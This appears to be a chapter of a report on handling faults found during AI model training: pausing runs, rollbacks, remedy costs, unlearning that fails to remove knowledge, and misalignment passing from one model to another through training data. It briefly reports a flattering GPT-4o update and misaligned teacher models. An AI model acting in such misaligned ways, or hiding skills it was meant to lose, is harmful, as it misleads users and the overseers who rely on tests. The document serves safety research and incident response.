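The emergency route already lets the engineer on duty pause the run. Any tester whose result crosses a preset limit should be able to do the same. In the three-level scheme, the head of capability testing helps approve high-risk changes, so testers must be able to pause the run without asking their own manager. They should have to record what they saw, but not prove it is harmful.

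*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar division of work between software and engineers for handling jumps in loss. Every 30 minutes, a program checks the recent loss and restarts the run from a checkpoint if the loss has stayed too high for ten steps. Engineers decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint. The program checks only the training loss, so a rise in a model's biological skill would not trigger a restart.

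### From the pause to a ruling

Continuing to train while staff investigate an alarm never wastes more computing time than pausing, but it carries other risks. If the investigation takes three days, a paused run loses those days whether or not the alarm is real, while a run that continues loses them only if it is real. However, someone could steal a checkpoint with a hazardous skill, and colleagues may start using it for other work. In reinforcement learning, the model may also be acting through tools. Each extra day also adds 0.1 trillion tokens of training that the team will be reluctant to discard.

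The team can avoid most of the idle time by returning to the checkpoint at 12.7 trillion tokens and training on the old data mix while it tests the suspect model. If the tests confirm a problem, this training already counts toward the repair.

A workable timetable has three steps:

1. At once, the person who stops the run saves a checkpoint, blocks its use elsewhere and turns off the automatic deletion of older ones.
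2. Within 24 hours, testers repeat the quick test on a freshly prepared copy of the same checkpoint.
3. Within three days, they finish the fuller tests, and two people who did not approve the change decide what happens next.

If nobody has ruled after three days, the run may continue only from the last known good checkpoint and without the change.

The second step matters because the fault may be in the test. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a program that converted checkpoints for testing and silently dropped one of their settings. The converted copies did worse than the originals, which explained part of an apparent decline. A similar error could also hide a dangerous gain.

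Staff should keep the checkpoints from before the change, from the last normal test and from the time of the alarm. They should also keep the test answers, the training data in its exact order and the logs of abandoned branches. Without those logs, the run can look much smoother than it was. In the first phase of training the largest K2-Horizon model, 184 of 267 episodes of abnormal loss occurred on branches that the team later abandoned.

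### Restoring the earlier state

A rollback has to restore more than the model's parameters. *SOLAR* (2026), which presents an automatic learning-rate controller, also lists the optimizer's internal values, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number state and the position in the data. In one test, the researchers raised the learning rate eightfold and then rolled back. The restored run matched the original to within 0.0000003 and read the same data. Keeping the checkpoints needed for rollback added 0.59% to the running time of a model with 1 billion parameters.

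Restoration can also fail without an error message. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems at Amazon, and in five of them the resumed run differed from the saved state. In one, the software did not restore the optimizer's step count, which put the loss off by as much as 3.7% compared with a run that had never stopped. Runs without a restart agreed with one another to within 0.02%. Sometimes the newest checkpoint is unusable. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a run of a 120-billion-parameter model that had to resume from a copy saved 100 steps earlier for this reason.

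A run may hit the same fault again even when it is restored accurately. Near step 199,555 of the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The program returned to step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more jumps followed. The program restarted the run from a later checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an earlier one worked. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, because an engineer can tell from them which checkpoint to examine.

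The team in the example should resume training only after it has removed the change and confirmed that the restored checkpoint gets the same biology score as before. The team should also replay a few hundred steps from just before the change and check that the loss matches the log.

### What each remedy costs

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The previous model still existed, so the company only had to move its users back.

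In the example run, no finished version of the better model exists. Rolling back to 12.7 trillion tokens discards 2 trillion tokens of training, which is 10% of the planned run and 20 days of work. The deepest rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 1% of its pretraining. Undoing a loss jump discards little training mainly because a program can detect the jump within an hour.

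| Remedy | Cost, using the example where it applies | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous released model | About a day for GPT-4o | High for the product; no effect on other models |
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint | 2 trillion tokens, 20 days | High if the checkpoint predates the fault and loads correctly |
| Retrain one stage | The length of the stage | High if the fault began in that stage |
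| Filter the new text and retrain from 12.7 trillion | 20 days, plus the filtering | Good, but depends on what the filter misses |
| Filter all the text and retrain from the start | 147 days to get back to 14.7 trillion | The most thorough, with the same dependence on the filter |
| Remove the knowledge afterwards | Small compared with retraining | Low if anyone can train the model further |
| Add a prompt or an output filter | Hours to days | Limits what users see; the model keeps the skill |

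The two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Nearly all the computation for a restart would go to retraining, so the team should filter all the data and start again only if the original 2% of life-science text was also part of the problem.

Restarting can also have some benefit. *No Second Run* describes stopping two pilot runs, at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and revising the recipe before a main run of about 11.8 trillion. After 3 trillion tokens, the main run averaged 59.9 on 22 benchmarks, compared with 56.5 for the second pilot.

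Prompts are the weakest remedy because users may be able to remove them. OpenAI's account of the goblins included a command that starts Codex without the instruction suppressing them. Removing that instruction is harmless, but a developer could not rely on a similar one to contain a biological skill. An output filter on the developer's servers is harder to bypass, although it gives no protection if someone steals the model's parameters.

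### Whether removed knowledge returns

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. If it worked, the team could keep all 2 trillion tokens of training. Most methods train the model to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its other abilities.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that gives the right answers has lost the knowledge it was meant to forget. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its parameters had kept much of its knowledge of Korean even though its outputs no longer showed it.

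Further training can also restore much of the hazardous biology performance that unlearning removes. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% on a biology test before unlearning and 38.9% afterwards. Within 25 steps of further training on 100 examples, it recovered 85% of the loss and scored 61.0%. A model unlearned with the paper's own method recovered more slowly but still reached 58.4% after 100 steps. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all the removed biology performance returned after 200 steps, and none of the methods tested withstood such training.

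Models that never learned the material take longer to acquire it than models that learned it and then had it removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model recovered unlearned material in 50 steps, while one trained on strictly filtered data needed 350. Newer unlearning methods are narrowing this gap. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, mainly changes the parts of the model specific to the unwanted subject. After attempts at relearning, it reduced the probability of hazardous answers by 4 to 40 times as much as five common methods did.

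*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even without an attacker, fine-tuning on harmless text can bring removed content back. If the example team unlearned the skill at 14.7 trillion tokens, the model would still train on another 5.3 trillion tokens of ordinary data, including biology. The team would do better to unlearn at the end and repeat it after every later update. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* finds that a developer who controls the parameters can do this with little compute, which makes unlearning more useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers than for one that anyone can download.

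Lee and colleagues also found a more durable method. After unlearning, they partly scrambled the parameters with random noise and trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60–80% of the computation of retraining from scratch. If the same ratio held for the example model, the repair would take as much computation as training on 9 to 12 trillion tokens. Going back 2 trillion tokens takes far less, so the method makes sense only for knowledge that the model acquired early. The main experiments used models with only about 100 million parameters.

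*DETER* (2026) intervenes even earlier, suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering out documents about it. This more than doubled the models' resistance to relearning it, compared with filtering alone. A team could use this method in a restarted run, but it cannot undo what a finished model has learned.

The team needs a better test of any repair than a low score. *Position* (2026) recommends comparing the repaired model with one trained without the unwanted data and checking whether the knowledge comes back after further training. The control branches from the earlier trial, which kept the 2% share, would be a rough reference. If the repaired model relearns a hazardous subject much faster than those branches learn it, the repair has mostly hidden the skill rather than removed it.

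### Faults that reach later models

A rollback repairs only one model, and by the time the team discovers the fault, other models may have started from the affected checkpoint or trained on its outputs. GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit this way.

Some traits may pass through data that contain no sign of them, so developers may not be able to find them by searching for a word, as they can with "goblin". In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), includes a test with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. The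 rate was about 8% for students trained on the teacher's written reasoning about school mathematics, which was filtered to remove wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. This limits where the finding applies, but successive versions of one company's model often share a base.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of all the parameters. In their experiments with open models, traits passed on with LoRA but not when they trained every parameter. The effect also usually vanished if the system prompt differed between training and testing. Cloud and colleagues ran many of their tests through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is undisclosed, so those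 results do not settle the dispute.

Under some conditions, a trait passed between models through training data can persist down a chain of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train chains of ten models, each on numbers written by the previous one. One starting model, fine-tuned to prefer owls, named them in every answer about animals. The first model trained on numbers did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untouched base model never did. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth model never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed a pattern linked to the preference. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their starting models' outputs mostly passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

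In these experiments, language models passed on preferences and misalignment, not expertise. The closest evidence on skills comes from Cloud and colleagues, whose toy network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random images. But those outputs were exact numerical values, which carry much more information than text. A model is more likely to pass a biological skill to a successor in the ordinary way, through answers that explain it.

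### A record of model descent

To find every affected model, a laboratory needs to record each model's starting checkpoint, the models that generated any of its training data, and the models that graded it. Graders belong in the record because *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student even when the teacher only scores text the student generated.

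In the example, staff would search for everything that used any checkpoint from the run, then follow the links from each project to the next. They might find these projects:

| Project | Link to the faulty run | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A small biology assistant | Started from the checkpoint at 13.7 trillion | Stop it and restart from a clean checkpoint |
| A coding model | Trained on answers written by the checkpoint at 14.2 trillion | Remove the answers, test the model and retrain that stage if necessary |
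| A mathematics model | The coding model graded its work | Test it and keep the link on record |
| A translation model | Started from the checkpoint at 12 trillion | None, because it predates the change |

A one-step search would miss the mathematics model. The record also has to cover informal uses, such as an engineer borrowing a checkpoint to write practice questions.

Where records are missing, a statistical test may help show whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares a model's responses with those of a suspected teacher. The test was positive for two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 and for all twelve of their known descendants. Before relying on such a test, a laboratory should try it on unrelated models of its own to find out how often it gives a false positive.

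### What a postmortem should contain

The internal postmortem is for people who have to prevent the next fault, so it needs details that the company would not publish:

| Subject | Internal record | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Old and new settings, requester, approvers and reasons | What changed, in general terms |
| Timeline | First sign, first person to notice, the stop and the ruling | Dates of the fault, its discovery and the repair |
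| Missed checks | Every test that passed, and why it missed the fault | Which kinds of test failed |
| Cause | Rival explanations and the experiments that excluded them | The likely cause and how certain it is |
| Extent | Affected checkpoints, data and descendants | Released models affected, and the share of their training |
| Repair | Restored checkpoint, proof that it loaded correctly, recovery tests | The remedy and any remaining risk |

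Near misses belong in the record too. *Apertus 1.5* describes how a script meant to remove test questions deleted a whole dataset because of one flagged sample. The team noticed before training began, so the error did no harm, but another laboratory could easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update four days after starting the rollback. It admitted that the release notes had too little information and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. An account published quickly will often be provisional, so the company should date it and correct it as experiments finish.

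Outside review can show what an account leaves out. OpenAI's expanded analysis of accidentally graded reasoning still omitted the total amount of reinforcement learning because that figure is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research considered it the most important missing fact. A company in that position could show the figure to a reviewer in confidence and let the reviewer publish a conclusion.

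If the example change had produced a dangerous skill, the company should also withhold details that would help others reproduce it. It could report that additional life-science text raised a biology score well above the forecast, without naming the documents or the laboratory methods involved.
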